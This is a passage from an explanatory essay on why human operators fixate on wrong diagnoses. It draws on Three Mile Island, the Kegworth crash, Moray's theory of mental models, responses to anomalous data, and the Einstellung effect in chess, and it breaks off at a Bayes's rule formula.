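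The leak lasted more than two hours, until the block valve was shut at 6:22, and it is still unclear who ended it. Shortly after six o'clock, a representative of Babcock & Wilcox, which supplied the reactor, asked by telephone whether the valve was shut, and soon heard someone report that it was. Edward Frederick, a control room operator, testified that a supervisor arriving for the next shift had suggested closing it, and that the crew did so because they could think of nothing else to do.

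Closing the valve was the right action, but it does not prove that anyone had diagnosed the problem correctly. Someone who understood that the reactor had been losing water all morning would presumably have turned the emergency pumps back up at once, but the operators took almost another hour to do so. By 6:48, as much as two-thirds of the core was above the water.

It is also doubtful how much of this was fixation. The Kemeny Commission blamed poor training, confusing procedures and a badly designed control room, where more than 100 alarms went off early in the accident. According to Devanney's *A Little Background*, the training simulator always made pressure and water level move in the same direction, and it stopped if an operator let the pressurizer fill. The crew held two wrong beliefs. They thought the relief valve was shut, a situation assessment that the available evidence and written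 procedures could have corrected. They also thought a full pressurizer meant plenty of water, a part of their mental model that training had reinforced. This second belief made the first harder to correct, because operators have little reason to look for a leak in a system that seems too full.

Another crew had already faced nearly the same problem on 24 September 1977, when a relief valve stuck open at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio, which had the same make of reactor. Derivan, the shift supervisor on duty, describes the event in *TMI Operators Took Actions They Were Trained to Take*. There, too, the water level rose as the pressure fell, and the operators wrongly cut back the emergency pumps. But Derivan revised his diagnosis, and the crew closed the block valve after about 20 minutes. The reactor was running at only 9% of full power, which made the leak far less dangerous. A Babcock & Wilcox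 engineer later warned in a company memo that the same event at full power could well have uncovered the core. Operators with the same misleading cues can therefore recover without outside help, though a single comparison cannot show what made the difference.

### Kegworth

The crew at Three Mile Island explained away evidence against their diagnosis, whereas the pilots in the Kegworth air crash received what looked like strong evidence for theirs.

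On 8 January 1989, a British Midland Boeing 737 was flying from London to Belfast when a fan blade broke in its left engine. The aircraft shook and the pilots smelled smoke. They decided that the right engine was failing and throttled it back, and the shaking and the smell lessened almost at once. They shut the right engine down and headed for East Midlands Airport. The damaged left engine lost power on the final approach. The aircraft crashed beside a motorway near Kegworth, and 47 of the 126 people on board died.

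Besnard, Greathead and Baxter (2004), in *When mental models go wrong*, argue that a coincidence led the pilots to keep their mistaken diagnosis. The autothrottle, which sets engine power automatically, had been changing the fuel supply to the damaged left engine to keep it at its target power. When the pilots disconnected the autothrottle, the left engine settled down and shook less. But they had also throttled back the right engine within seconds of disconnecting it, and they credited the improvement to that.

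The reduced shaking after the pilots throttled back the right engine was evidence for their diagnosis, given what they knew. Throttling back would very probably have reduced the shaking if the right engine had been failing, and there was no obvious reason for the shaking to stop if the left engine was failing. An unbiased person would also have become more confident, so it is hard to call this confirmation bias. The pilots lacked a second test, such as briefly restoring power to the right engine to see whether the shaking came back.

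The captain's mental model also contributed. On earlier versions of the 737, cabin air came mainly from the right engine, so smoke in the cabin suggested a fault in that engine. This was no longer true of the newer version.

The fixation came later, when the pilots had chances to reconsider. The gauge for the left engine kept showing strong vibration, although such gauges had a reputation for unreliability on older aircraft. The captain began to review what the pilots had seen, but radio messages interrupted him. Some passengers and cabin crew had seen flames coming from the left engine, but nobody told the pilots, even though the captain had announced over the loudspeaker that the trouble was on the right.

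### Fresh eyes

In the year after Three Mile Island, researchers began watching nuclear crews handle faults in a full-scale training simulator. Woods and Hollnagel recall one operator who repeatedly checked the reactor displays at the right moment. When the observers asked why, the operators gave only vague answers. Operators who can't explain why they checked a display probably can't explain why they failed to check one either, so researchers need to observe crews as well as interview them.

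The best-known result comes from a 1984 study, summarised in James Reason's *Human Error* (1990), in which David Woods analysed how 23 experienced nuclear crews handled 99 simulated emergencies. The crews noticed about half of their own slips (actions they intended correctly but carried out wrongly) but none of their own misdiagnoses, which were discovered only when someone from outside looked at the situation afresh.

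The difference arises because a slip usually produces a result that the operator did not expect or intend, which exposes the error. After a misdiagnosis, the operator does what he or she meant to do, so there is no such mismatch. The finding may be less absolute than it sounds, because researchers may be unable to count wrong ideas that a crew drops within a few seconds. Woods and colleagues later wrote, more cautiously, that it "usually takes a person with a fresh point of view" to break a fixation. Derivan's recovery at Davis-Besse is an exception.

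*Behind Human Error* suggests providing this fresh view by bringing in someone with a different background, having some team members form their own opinions separately, or asking one person to criticise the others' assessment. Better displays might also help, since poor feedback about the state of the plant often contributes to fixation.

However, an outsider does not always correct a mistaken diagnosis. George Kunder, a senior engineer, reached the Three Mile Island control room at about 4:45 and noticed something odd. He later told the Kemeny Commission that he had never seen the pressurizer level so high while the pressure was so low. But the block valve stayed open for another hour and a half. Newcomers usually learn about a problem from the people already stuck on it, and may adopt their diagnosis along with the facts. Forming a view separately avoids this, but an emergency may not allow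 enough time.

Advice can also help fixated operators only if they listen to it, and Van der Vlugt and Wieringa note that the operators De Keyser and Woods observed did not. Van der Vlugt and Wieringa argue that anyone trying to help should first work out why the operator's behaviour makes sense to the operator, an idea they borrow from the psychologist Paul Watzlawick. They admit that Watzlawick's methods take days or even years, whereas an operator may have only minutes, and they had not tested the idea in a control room.

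### Too little persistence

Research on anaesthetists suggests that fixation is not the only danger, and that it can also be a mistake to give up a diagnosis as soon as anything contradicts it. Rudolph, Morrison and Carroll (2009), in *The dynamics of action-oriented problem solving*, studied 39 trainee anaesthetists who faced a simulated patient with a breathing problem. In this garden-path problem, the signs first suggested a spasm of the airways, which is common and treatable with drugs, but the real cause was a plug of mucus in the breathing tube.

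The trainees fell into four groups:

| Behaviour | Trainees |
|---|---|
| Fixated: kept to one diagnosis | 11 |
| Jumped from one diagnosis to another without testing any properly | 17 |
| Adapted: tested a diagnosis, dropped it when it failed, and moved on | 9 |
| Stalled: reached no real diagnosis | 2 |

More trainees failed by jumping between diagnoses than by fixating. Their behaviour resembles "everything but that", which De Keyser and Woods count as fixation, so some of these trainees would count as fixated under that definition but not in this study. The distinction matters for training because telling people to keep an open mind may help someone who is stuck on a spasm, but could make things worse for someone who already abandons each diagnosis before fully testing it.

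Rudolph, Morrison and Carroll then built a computer model to explain how these behaviours arise. In the model, a doctor acts on a diagnosis, interprets the results and considers alternatives at the same time. Testing a diagnosis takes several steps, and the useful information may come only at the end. A doctor who becomes a little more confident along the way will finish the test and learn from it. A doctor who gains too little confidence gives up before the result arrives, and one who gains too much explains the result away. Some confirmation bias can therefore help people solve a problem, because it keeps them working on one idea long enough to find out it is wrong.

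This theory comes from one group of trainees in one simulated emergency, and the researchers developed the model from the same data it explains. But it fits the arithmetic of garden-path problems, in which even an operator who weighs the evidence correctly keeps the wrong diagnosis for a while. The trainees who adapted did start with a favourite diagnosis, but they carried out its treatment far enough to see that it was not working, and then checked the tube.

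## How a simplified mental model absorbs contrary evidence

An operator who drops one diagnosis for another is still choosing among the faults that their mental model allows them to imagine. If the model leaves out the part that has failed, switching between diagnoses won't identify the fault. Neville Moray's theory of mental models, developed in papers from 1987 to 1999, explains how such a gap can go unnoticed for years and how an operator can account for a failure without discovering it.

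### A model that leaves things out

A large plant has more variables than anyone can read or remember, so an operator has to work from a simplified mental model. In *Mental Workload, Mental Models, and Supervisory Control*, Moray describes how operators build this model by learning which variables move together, which lets them estimate most of the variables from a few readings. They come to treat a group of flows and pressures as "a pump", and several pumps as "the cooling system". Each grouping leaves fewer things to think about, so an expert can follow a plant while looking at only a small part of it.

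Moray took the idea of a model as a mapping from Ashby's 1956 book on cybernetics. The map is many-to-one, meaning that several states of the plant become a single state of the model. It is also a homomorphism if the model, despite being simpler, keeps step with the plant. Let *s* be the plant's present state and *f* its dynamics, the rule that determines the next state. Let *h* be the simplifying map and *g* the model's own rule for what happens next. The model is faithful wherever

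*h*(*f*(*s*)) = *g*(*h*(*s*))

On the left, the plant moves to its next state and the operator then simplifies the result. On the right, the operator simplifies the current state first and then uses the model to work out the next one. If the two sides agree, the details the model leaves out made no difference to the prediction.

Suppose an operator of the invented plant has a mental model with a valve but no pump. The plant's state consists of the pump (on or off), the valve (open or closed) and the flow (water or none). Under *f*, the pump and valve stay as they are, and a moment later water flows only if the pump is on and the valve is open. The map *h* drops the pump and keeps the rest. Under *g*, water flows whenever the valve is open.

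| Pump | Valve | What the plant does next | What the model predicts | Do they agree? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| On | Open | Water flows | Water flows | Yes |
| Off | Open | No flow | Water flows | No |
| On | Closed | No flow | No flow | Yes |
| Off | Closed | No flow | No flow | Yes |

The model merges the two rows with an open valve and the two with a closed valve. Merging the closed-valve rows does no harm, because a closed valve stops the water whether or not the pump is running. Merging the open-valve rows is harmless only while the pump is running. If the pump always runs, the model predicts the flow perfectly, and the operator has one less thing to track.

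When the pump can stop, the equation fails, and no change to *g* can fix it. "Valve open" can then lead to two outcomes, depending on whether the pump is running, and a model that treats both cases as one state cannot predict which will happen. The operator needs a different *h* that includes the pump's state.

An operator who believes that pumps either run or stop has made a similar simplification. Their model includes a pump, but they count every degree of weak pumping as "running".

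### The cheap repair and the costly one

Now the pump stops while the valve is open. The light shows an open valve but the gauge shows no flow, which is impossible under the model.

The smallest repair is to decide that the valve has stuck shut and the light is wrong. The model predicts no flow through a closed valve, which agrees with all the evidence except the light, which the operator now considers faulty. The operator has revised a situation assessment but left *h* and *g* unchanged. A slightly larger repair loosens *g*, for instance by adding that this valve sometimes blocks the water even when it is open. The model becomes less precise but keeps the same parts.

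Adding the pump is the harder way to repair the mental model. The operator has to think of a component that was never in the model, work out where it sits and what it does, and perhaps reinterpret earlier faults that seemed to come from the valve.

Blaming an odd reading on a stuck valve or a failed light, rather than revising the mental model, is often sensible. These faults do happen, and an operator who rethought the whole plant after every odd reading would get little else done. But such an explanation can account for the reading even when it is wrong. Tullio and colleagues, summarising Moray's theory, describe a model so ingrained that people try to fit a fault into it when they should be rethinking it. They call this "cognitive lockup", here meaning lockup on a mental model, and add that it is hardest to break in someone with long experience of the system.

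The equation shows that an easy repair is available, but not why people prefer it. Explaining that preference requires a further assumption about effort or confidence, and Moray gives a reason to expect effort to matter. To locate a fault, an operator who has been thinking about "the cooling system" must go back to considering individual pumps, flows and pressures. This sharply increases the number of things to consider when the fault has already added to the workload.

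### Confidence without a test

Confidence in a simplified model grows during normal running. An operator who has watched the plant for ten years without a pump failure has seen the model make thousands of correct predictions. But a model that included the pump would have made the same predictions, and an observation supports one model over another only if that model makes it more likely than the other does. So none of those predictions tested whether the pump could safely be left out.

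The operator is right to trust the model in the conditions where it has worked, but not to trust it equally when the pump has stopped. This mistake is hard for the operator to notice because the model leaves out the pump, and the untested condition can't be described without it.

Sheridan (1984), in *Interaction of Human Cognitive Models and Computer-based Models in Supervisory Control*, distinguishes knowledge from calibration. Sheridan defines knowledge as having specific expectations, and measures it by how much those expectations reduce uncertainty. If a system has four equally likely states, someone who is certain it is in one particular state has two bits of knowledge, even if they are wrong. Calibration is the match between the person's expectations and the truth. Years of normal running can make an operator's expectations very specific without making them better calibrated for a pump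 failure.

Sheridan also points out a limit of Bayesian updating, the standard rule for revising probabilities in light of evidence. A hypothesis that starts with zero probability stays at zero, however much evidence arrives. "The pump has failed" is in much the same position for an operator whose mental model has no pump, although the operator never considered and rejected it. People can think of a new hypothesis, but that is a different mental act from reweighing the old ones.

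Physics students seem to keep untested beliefs in a similar way. Rouse and Morris cite studies by diSessa, McCloskey and Clement in which students went on believing naive theories of motion, such as that anything moving must have a force pushing it along, after teachers had taught them the correct ones. Rouse and Morris suggest that students may keep these ideas because everyday life seldom contradicts them. Friction is nearly always present, so a box stops when people stop pushing it, much as the plant's water always flows if the pump never fails. Rouse and Morris also allow that the students may simply not have become experts yet.

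### Causes and three sources of error

In *A lattice theory approach to the structure of mental models* (1990), Moray gave the theory a more detailed structure. In mathematics, a lattice is an ordered set in which any two items have a nearest common item above them and a nearest common item below. Each link in Moray's lattice means "is caused by". In the plant, one link runs from the flow to the pump and another from the flow to the valve. The operator's lattice is a set of beliefs about causes, and a homomorphism relates it to the causal structure of the real plant.

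One person can have several such lattices for the same plant. In Moray's example, the steam temperature rose because the operator turned a control clockwise, because the neutron flux increased, and because the operator wanted more electricity. All three explanations can be true, but each belongs to a different way of thinking about causes. Apprentices mostly learn what happens when they turn the control, while universities teach the physics. Moray argues that unless someone shows trainees how the two correspond, they never connect what they learn in one model with the other.

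Moray offers this as a reason why teaching theory does so little to improve fault-finding. The finding is fairly well supported. Rouse and Morris list several independent studies of process control in which explicit teaching of principles did not improve performance and sometimes made it worse. Separate lattices would explain these results, but a simpler possible explanation is that the operators did not need the principles for their tasks.

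The 1990 paper identifies three sources of error, and the accidents at Three Mile Island and Kegworth include examples of all three. One is a wrong link. The Three Mile Island operators, for example, linked the relief valve's light to the position of the valve, but the light showed only the control signal.

A model can also become wrong because the system has changed. The Kegworth captain's belief about smoke in the cabin had become outdated in this way. In the invented plant, the model that left out the pump was accurate until the pump failed.

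The remaining source of error is ambiguity in mapping from the model back to the parts. Simplifying merges several things into one, so one state in the model can have several possible causes. "No flow" could be due to the valve or the pump, and the model doesn't guarantee that an operator will pick the right one. The Three Mile Island operators had merged the water level in the pressurizer with the amount of water in the whole system, so they took a high level to mean that the system had enough water.

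Unlike the other two, ambiguity can mislead even an operator who has no false beliefs about causes. More training would not help such an operator, but an additional gauge might.

### Evidence that a model cannot absorb

If Moray is right, the kind of evidence matters more than the amount. Normal operation, however long it continues, cannot reveal that an operator's model has merged separate parts of the system. Neither can a fault that looks like one already in the model, such as a stopped pump that looks like a closed valve. Rechecking the flow gauge does not help, because a small adjustment to the model already explains the reading.

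Observations contradict a mental model when no combination of states of its parts could produce them. Suppose the operator opens up the valve and finds it clear, with no water coming through. This rules out the valve as the cause and shows that the light was correct. The falling level in the tank rules out a faulty flow gauge. Each independent observation eliminates another explanation within the model, until the operator has to look for a cause outside it.

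The most useful observation directly distinguishes the states that the simplified model merges. In the plant, a pressure gauge between the pump and the valve would do this, because the pressure there is high when the pump runs against a closed valve and low when the pump is stopped. From a low reading, even an operator who had never thought about a pump would at least learn that the trouble lies upstream of the valve.

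The theory does not predict how many such observations a person needs before rebuilding the model, or whether the new one will be better. It also assumes that people know how the system normally behaves. Tullio and colleagues, who used the theory to interpret their field study of an intelligent system, doubted that it applied to office workers with only five weeks' experience.

### Identifying someone's mental model

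To test any of this, a researcher has to find out what model an operator has. *Experiments on a lattice theory of operator mental models* (Lee and Moray, 1989) describes laboratory tests of the theory, but it is a one-page conference paper, which is little support for such a broad theory.

Rouse and Morris had explained four years earlier why such experiments are hard. They cite a 1982 study in which Kessel and Wickens found that people trained by controlling a system manually later monitored an automatic one better than people trained only by monitoring. Kessel and Wickens inferred that the two groups had different mental models. Rouse and Morris think such experiments reveal little about a model's form or structure, because performance also depends on what people perceive and how they respond.

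Other researchers assume a particular mental model, calculate how a person with that model would perform, and adjust the model until the results match observed performance. But there are infinitely many imperfect models, and a good match does not show that the chosen model is the right one. In the plant, an operator whose mental model leaves out the pump will check the valve first, but so may an operator who understands the pump perfectly and has never known it to fail.

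Moray's theory makes it even harder to determine which mental model an operator holds. If a simplified model and a complete one give the same predictions in normal running, a researcher cannot tell them apart by watching operators under those conditions. The researcher has to stage a fault in which the parts merged in the simplified model behave differently, and even then an operator may respond wrongly because of a missed reading. Rouse and Morris discuss three studies, one of them Rouse's own, in which people predicted a system's future states and seemed to have inaccurate models. The participants may have been attending to other patterns in the display, such as how often the readings reversed direction, and have formed the best model they could from those.

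People's own accounts of their mental models can be incomplete or wrong. Air traffic controllers in one study struggled to put their "picture" of the traffic into words, and process operators in another described what they would do and then did something different. Rouse and Morris consider verbal reports more useful when a task already requires people to reason explicitly, and behaviour more useful when the task leaves them little choice. Combining methods helps, but they doubt that anyone will capture a mental model completely, partly because it probably has no single, fixed form. This makes it harder to show that a mental model has persisted, since a person who gives the same explanation in two interviews may be remembering the first answer.

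Replying at a 1996 symposium, *New Methods for Modeling Human-Machine Interaction*, Moray, Conant and Jamieson conceded that there was "little empirical evidence" about the structure of people's models or how these affect performance. Conant presented a method that used information theory to work out the structure of a complex system, and Jamieson applied it to a simulated industrial process. The experiment suggested that a manageable number of key variables could represent the system, and that successful operators found those variables and used the relationships between them. Moray returned to the problem two years later in *Identifying mental models of complex human-machine systems*.

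Conant's method avoids the weakness of verbal reports because it does not rely on what operators say about themselves. But it detects which variables carry information about one another, whereas the links in Moray's lattice represent beliefs about causes. An operator might use two readings together for years without any view on which causes the other, or whether something missing from the model causes both.

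## What people do with an observation that does not fit

Moray's theory explains why an operator can usually find a small repair that saves a mental model. It does not predict which repair people will choose, or whether they will notice that they need one. For example, an operator who has diagnosed a stuck valve can hold on to that diagnosis in four ways when a light shows the valve open. The operator may overlook the light, disbelieve it, interpret it so that the valve is still stuck, or accept that the diagnosis was slightly wrong and patch it. A brighter light would help an operator who had overlooked it, but not one who thought it was broken.

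### Eight responses to one light

Chinn and Brewer (1993), in *The Role of Anomalous Data in Knowledge Acquisition*, wanted to know why science lessons so often leave students' beliefs unchanged. They collected cases from classrooms, psychology experiments and the history of science, and sorted them by three questions: whether the person accepts the data, explains the data, and changes the theory. This gave them seven responses. Chinn and Brewer (1998), in *An Empirical-Test of a Taxonomy of Responses to Anomalous Data in Science*, found that the list generally held up but needed an eighth response, which is to profess uncertainty about whether the data are valid. In the pump-and-valve plant, the eight look like this:

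| Response | What the operator makes of the light | Accepts it? | Explains it? | Changes the diagnosis? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ignoring | Nothing; goes on freeing the valve | No | No | No |
| Rejecting | "The light is broken." | No | Yes | No |
| Being uncertain | "That light may or may not be right." | Undecided | No | No |
| Excluding | "Panel lights are a matter for the electricians." | Yes, or undecided | No | No |
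| Holding in abeyance | "Odd. I'll work out why later, but it's the valve." | Yes | Not yet | No |
| Reinterpreting | "The light shows that the valve's motor has turned. The plate inside is still stuck." | Yes | Yes | No |
| Making a peripheral change | "The valve is open, but dirt has clogged it." | Yes | Yes | Partly |
| Changing the theory | "The valve is fine. It's the pump." | Yes | Yes | Yes |

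Students in school laboratories often disbelieve what they observe. In a study by Johsua and Dupin, most students thought that a light bulb used up some of the current passing through it. Their teacher put a meter on each side of the bulb, and both meters showed the same current. Many students blamed the equipment, declaring it "bust" or asking to change the bulb and the battery. Pickering and Monts studied chemistry undergraduates whose results were correct but contradicted their expectations. Of these students, 45% called the results wrong, and nearly half of those could give only a vague reason or none.

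Reinterpretation is harder to spot, because the person accepts the reading. Piaget asked young children what would happen when he put one weight in each pan of a balance, and most expected one pan to sink. When the pans stayed level, a six-year-old decided that both weights were too light.

People can also patch a belief by accepting the observation and adding an assumption that preserves the belief. One of Galileo's opponents looked through the telescope and conceded that the Moon had mountains, but maintained that a perfectly transparent crystal sphere enclosed them, so that the Moon was still a perfect sphere.

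Excluding an observation and holding it in abeyance do not clearly belong to any of the four points of failure. The person may well believe the observation but does not let it affect the theory. Karmiloff-Smith and Inhelder watched six- and seven-year-olds who thought that every block balances at its middle. When the children were faced with blocks that had lead hidden in one end, they declared those blocks impossible to balance and stopped worrying about them. Astronomers of the late 1800s knew that Mercury's orbit did not match Newton's mechanics, but trusted that someone would eventually find an explanation consistent with Newton.

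Chinn and Brewer think people may decide whether to believe an observation, how to explain it and whether to change their theory all at the same time, so the four points are not steps in a fixed order. An operator might then doubt the light partly because believing it would mean starting the diagnosis again.

Chinn and Brewer chose clear examples from a very wide literature, so their list shows how people can respond to contrary evidence but not how often each response occurs. Their conclusion that scientists and students respond in the same basic ways therefore means only that nearly every response appears in both groups.

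The "theory" in the table is the operator's diagnosis. An operator can change the diagnosis completely while keeping a wrong mental model. In a study that recorded only the diagnosis, this would count as a success.

Chinn and Brewer also list conditions that make people more likely to change a theory: a plausible alternative, credible and unambiguous data, and several lines of evidence that agree. People are less likely to change a theory that is entrenched, meaning that it has a lot of evidence behind it and helps explain many other things. An operator's mental model becomes entrenched over years of normal operation.

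It is particularly hard to judge whether data are credible in a control room, because instruments do fail. Gorman (1986) gave people a task in which they had to discover a rule, and told some of them that there was a 20% chance that any result contradicting their hypothesis was an error. They often rejected such results, apparently assuming that each one was an error. The possibility of error also made it harder for groups to abandon a rule they had clearly disproved. The Kegworth pilots were in a similar position, because their vibration gauge was of a type with a poor reputation. People who know that some readings are wrong have a reason to take another reading, but they can also use that knowledge to dismiss every reading they dislike.

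### Where chess players look

A person can overlook an observation because an idea they already have directs their eyes elsewhere. This is an example of the Einstellung effect, in which a familiar solution comes to mind at once and keeps people from finding a better one. Luchins demonstrated the effect in 1942 with puzzles about measuring water in jugs. After people had solved several puzzles by one method, he gave them a similar-looking puzzle that needed a simpler method, and many called it insoluble. Others who saw only that last puzzle solved it quickly.

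Bilalić, McLeod and Gobet (2008), in *Why good thoughts block better ones*, looked for the mechanism in expert chess players. The players had to find the quickest win in a position that offered two. One was a five-move sequence that every good player knows, and the other was less familiar but took only three moves. A second group saw the same position with one piece moved so that the familiar sequence no longer worked.

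The players in both groups were Candidate Masters, about three standard deviations better than the average chess player. All of them found the shorter win when the familiar one was unavailable, but none did when it was available. Players in the first group said that they had spotted the familiar win and were looking for a faster one. But an eye tracker, which recorded how long they looked at squares that mattered to only one of the solutions, showed that they looked mostly at the squares of the solution they already had.

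Stronger players resisted the effect better. In *The Mechanism of the Einstellung (Set) Effect*, Bilalić, McLeod and Gobet report an earlier experiment in which half of the International Masters found the shorter win when a familiar one was also available, compared with 18% of the Masters and none of the Candidate Masters. All of them found it when the familiar win was removed. With the familiar win present, each group performed about as well as players three standard deviations weaker who had no familiar solution to distract them. The effect also persisted after the familiar win was removed. Experts who had first struggled with the two-solution position took 78 seconds to solve the altered one, while comparable experts who had not seen the first position took 37.

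The comparison between the two positions is strong evidence that the familiar win kept players from finding the other one. The eye movements are weaker evidence of how it did so, because a player who has failed to think of anything else has little reason to look elsewhere. The steady gaze could therefore be a result of being stuck as well as a cause. The eye movements do show that players' reports of having looked for alternatives are unreliable, even when sincere.

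Sheridan and Reingold (2013), in *The Mechanisms and Boundary Conditions of the Einstellung Effect in Chess*, replicated the result and found a limit to it. They gave 17 expert and 17 novice players up to three minutes to choose the best move in each of 12 positions, eight of which disguised the study's purpose. In one position, the familiar-looking move was good but not the best. Eight players in each group chose it, and they kept looking at the part of the board relevant to it until the end. The nine experts who chose the best move gradually shifted their attention elsewhere. In three other positions, the familiar-looking move was a blunder. No expert chose it, most novices avoided it, and both groups gradually shifted their attention away from it.

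So people are least likely to let go of a familiar idea when it is partly right. The evidence for this is thin, since only one chess position offered a move that was good but not the best. If the pattern holds more widely, the most dangerous wrong diagnosis for an operator is one that seems to work, as the one at Kegworth did. Chess players can also work out from the board that a move will lose, whereas an operator often cannot see that a diagnosis is bad until the plant responds.

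The chess study also differs from operator fixation because the players missed a better solution, whereas a fixated operator misses evidence that a belief is false. Nothing on the chessboard contradicted the familiar win, which did lead to checkmate. Bilalić and colleagues think the same mechanism may underlie confirmation bias and several other errors, but they present this as a proposal for future work.

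### Shields and frames

People who notice contrary evidence but keep their belief usually defend it with an argument. Feltovich, Coulson and Spiro (2001) used the term "knowledge shields" for the arguments that learners use to protect a misconception. Chinn and Brewer's list classifies the responses people end up with, while knowledge shields are the reasoning that leads to those responses. An operator who thinks "that light always plays up in cold weather" would reject the light as evidence, and one who thinks "it only matters at full flow" would exclude it. Either argument might be true, which is part of what makes it useful as a shield.

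In *FOCUS*, a report for the US Army, Sieck, Klein and colleagues (2007) included knowledge shields in a broader account known as data/frame theory. *A Resources Model for Distributed Sensemaking* describes it as the most influential theory of sensemaking among researchers who study decisions in real settings. A frame is whatever structure a person uses to account for events, such as a story or a map. One or two striking observations usually suggest the first frame, which then guides what the person looks for next. The drop in flow suggested the operator's frame, "the valve is stuck".

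The theory names six things a person may do with a frame:

- **Elaborate it:** the operator works out how long the valve has been stuck and what else that would affect.
- **Question it:** the light shows the valve open, and the operator wonders whether the valve is really at fault.
- **Preserve it:** the operator uses a knowledge shield, or explains the light away.
- **Compare it with another:** the operator looks for a reading that would distinguish a stuck valve from a weak pump.
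- **Seek a new one:** with no good explanation left, the operator looks for clues that might suggest one.
- **Reframe:** the operator settles on the pump, and goes back to readings dismissed earlier.

Sieck and colleagues drew part of this from 14 accounts of getting lost while driving, supplied by volunteers at their own company. Drivers can "bend the map" by explaining away a landmark that does not match and driving on, so that one misidentified landmark leads to the next.

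Data/frame theory makes it harder to separate failing to notice an observation from misinterpreting it. In Chinn and Brewer's scheme, a person receives data and then responds to them. For Sieck and colleagues, the frame helps to determine what counts as data, so an operator thinking about the valve may treat a slight change in the pump's sound as background noise. They also doubt that experts have a complete mental model of any complex, open system. They think most experts rely on fragments, such as local links between cause and effect, and assemble them as needed. Moray's operator, by contrast, has a simplified model of the whole plant. If experts do work from fragments, a wrong one could go uncorrected for years simply because it is rarely needed.

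The theory describes how people preserve or question a frame, but gives little basis for predicting which they will do. The six activities are also hard to tell apart in practice. When coders analysed what army officers had said while thinking aloud, the data supported only three categories: elaborating, questioning and comparing.

### Beliefs that outlive their evidence

Contrary evidence can challenge a belief, and so can the discovery that the original evidence was worthless. Suppose the operator blamed the valve because of a grinding noise, and a colleague then explains that the noise came from a passing trolley. The operator should now disregard the noise and suspect the valve and the pump equally again.

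Ross, Lepper and Hubbard (1975), in *Perseverance in self-perception and social perception*, tested whether people's beliefs return to the starting point in this way. Their two experiments involved 60 high school students and 144 undergraduates, all female. The experimenters gave each participant an unfamiliar task and told her she had done well or badly. They then explained that they had chosen this result at random in advance. Participants' impressions of their own ability still reflected the false result. In the second experiment, other students observed the task and the explanation, and their impressions of the participant persisted too.

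Ross and colleagues report that a fuller debriefing, in which the experimenters also discussed how such impressions outlast their evidence, worked better and generally removed participants' false beliefs about themselves. Some participants may have only said they had changed their minds, since hearing about the effect told them which answer the experimenters hoped for. Participants also had some reason to doubt the ordinary debriefing, because it came from people who had just admitted to deceiving them.

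Anderson, Lepper and Ross (1980), in *Perseverance of Social Theories*, studied beliefs about how the world works, which are closer to a mental model than beliefs about a person are. Participants read two case studies of firefighters. For some, the cases suggested that people who take risks make better firefighters, and for others the opposite. Some participants also wrote an explanation of why the relationship might hold. The experimenters then told them that the cases were fictitious. Participants still held the beliefs, and more strongly if they had written an explanation.

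A participant could defend this, because the reason they thought of does not depend on the fictitious cases: a bold firefighter reaches people whom a cautious one would leave behind. But an equally good reason supports the opposite belief: a cautious firefighter is less likely to need rescuing. The experimenters' choice of cases determined which reason each participant looked for. Anderson and New, in *Argument availability as a mediator of social theory perseverance*, suggest that belief may depend on how readily causal arguments for each side come to mind. If so, writing an explanation makes arguments for one side easier to recall, and discrediting the cases does not undermine those arguments. Anderson, in *Inoculation and counterexplanation debiasing techniques in the perseverance of social theories*, pursued the obvious remedy of having people explain the other side.

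The two sets of experiments support each other, but the second is not an independent replication of the first because Ross and Lepper worked on both. Applying the result to operators is an extrapolation. Operators routinely explain their diagnoses to colleagues, in logs and at shift changes. If explaining a belief entrenches it, each explanation could make a wrong diagnosis harder to drop. But it also exposes the diagnosis to someone who may object, whereas the students who wrote about firefighters had no such audience.

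### Experience and the habit of asking why

Chinn and Brewer's students were often wrong about the physics they were learning, and neither they nor the chess players were operating a machine while they reasoned. Operators have training, procedures and repeated readings from the same equipment. Research on experienced people gives some reason to expect operators to do better, though not consistently.

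In one of Dunbar's studies of scientific reasoning, which Sieck and colleagues summarise, participants in a simulated laboratory began with a wrong hypothesis about how genes control other genes, then obtained results that contradicted it. Those who kept looking for support for the hypothesis never discovered the real mechanism, while those who set out to explain the odd results tended to find it. When Dunbar later observed biologists at work, the more experienced ones were more willing to abandon a hypothesis, but the very experienced sometimes went too far and discarded good data that confirmed what they thought. Trickett, Trafton and Schunn note that historical studies of scientists are also mixed. Some famous scientists made discoveries by pursuing surprising results, while Michael Faraday is said to have sought confirmation early and disconfirmation only later.

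Sieck and colleagues tested whether soldiers with relevant experience also ask why. The participants were 20 civilians, 23 people who had nearly finished training in information operations (the military work of influencing what people believe and do), and 17 who had done such work in the field. Peers had named four of the 17 as experts. Everyone read about a real case in Kosovo, where US forces had been escorting a bus that took Serb students to college. After the forces withdrew the armoured escort, the number of riders fell from between 60 and 80 a day to 10.

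Most participants, 73%, recognised this drop as the central problem. Very few asked the question it invites, which is why the students had stopped riding:

| Group | Asked why students stopped riding | Asked who was making the decision |
|---|---|---|
| Civilians | 10% | 5% |
| Trainees | 4% | 9% |
| Field experience, not named as experts | 23% | 23% |
| Named as experts | 50% | 50% |

These percentages mean that about eight of the 60 people asked why. Noticing an anomaly and believing it were evidently not enough to make people question their picture of the situation. People with field experience were three to four times as likely to ask each question, but 50% of the expert group is only two people. Experience also did not help anyone guess the answer, which was that the students' mothers were keeping them at home. Only three participants suggested that families were behind it.

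A second scenario, about an Afghan governor whose loyalty was in doubt, gave a less clear result. People with field experience considered more hypotheses than the trainees did (an average of 1.4 compared with 0.8), and 77% of them questioned the evidence against the governor, compared with 45% of civilians. But they also began more confident than the civilians that they understood the situation. Sieck and colleagues call the evidence that expertise reduces fixation "quite mixed".

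These officers are a better guide to operators than students or chess players are, because they had professional experience and faced ambiguous evidence. However, they worked from a written summary, with the relevant facts already selected and put in order. An operator has to find the anomaly in a panel of readings, and may have to keep a tank from running dry before there is time to work out what caused the anomaly.

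## When holding on to a belief is a mistake

People who call an operator fixated usually mean that the operator made a mistake. But an operator who keeps a belief despite contrary evidence may be right to keep it, as the crew at Three Mile Island were when they first explained away the hot drain pipe. A charge of error therefore needs an argument, and the argument has four premises:

1. Contrary evidence was available to the operator at the time.
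2. The evidence favoured a rival belief over the one the operator held.
3. The rival belief was within the operator's reach, meaning that someone with the same training could have thought of it.
4. The evidence was strong enough to outweigh what the operator already had good reason to believe.

If all four are true, the operator should have changed their mind. Otherwise, the operator was not wrong to hold the belief, even if it was false.

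### What two signs are worth

Whether new evidence outweighs an earlier belief is partly a matter of arithmetic. Bayes's rule, applied to the stuck valve and the failing pump, is:

new odds = old odds × (chance of the observation if the valve is stuck ÷ chance of it if the pump is failing)

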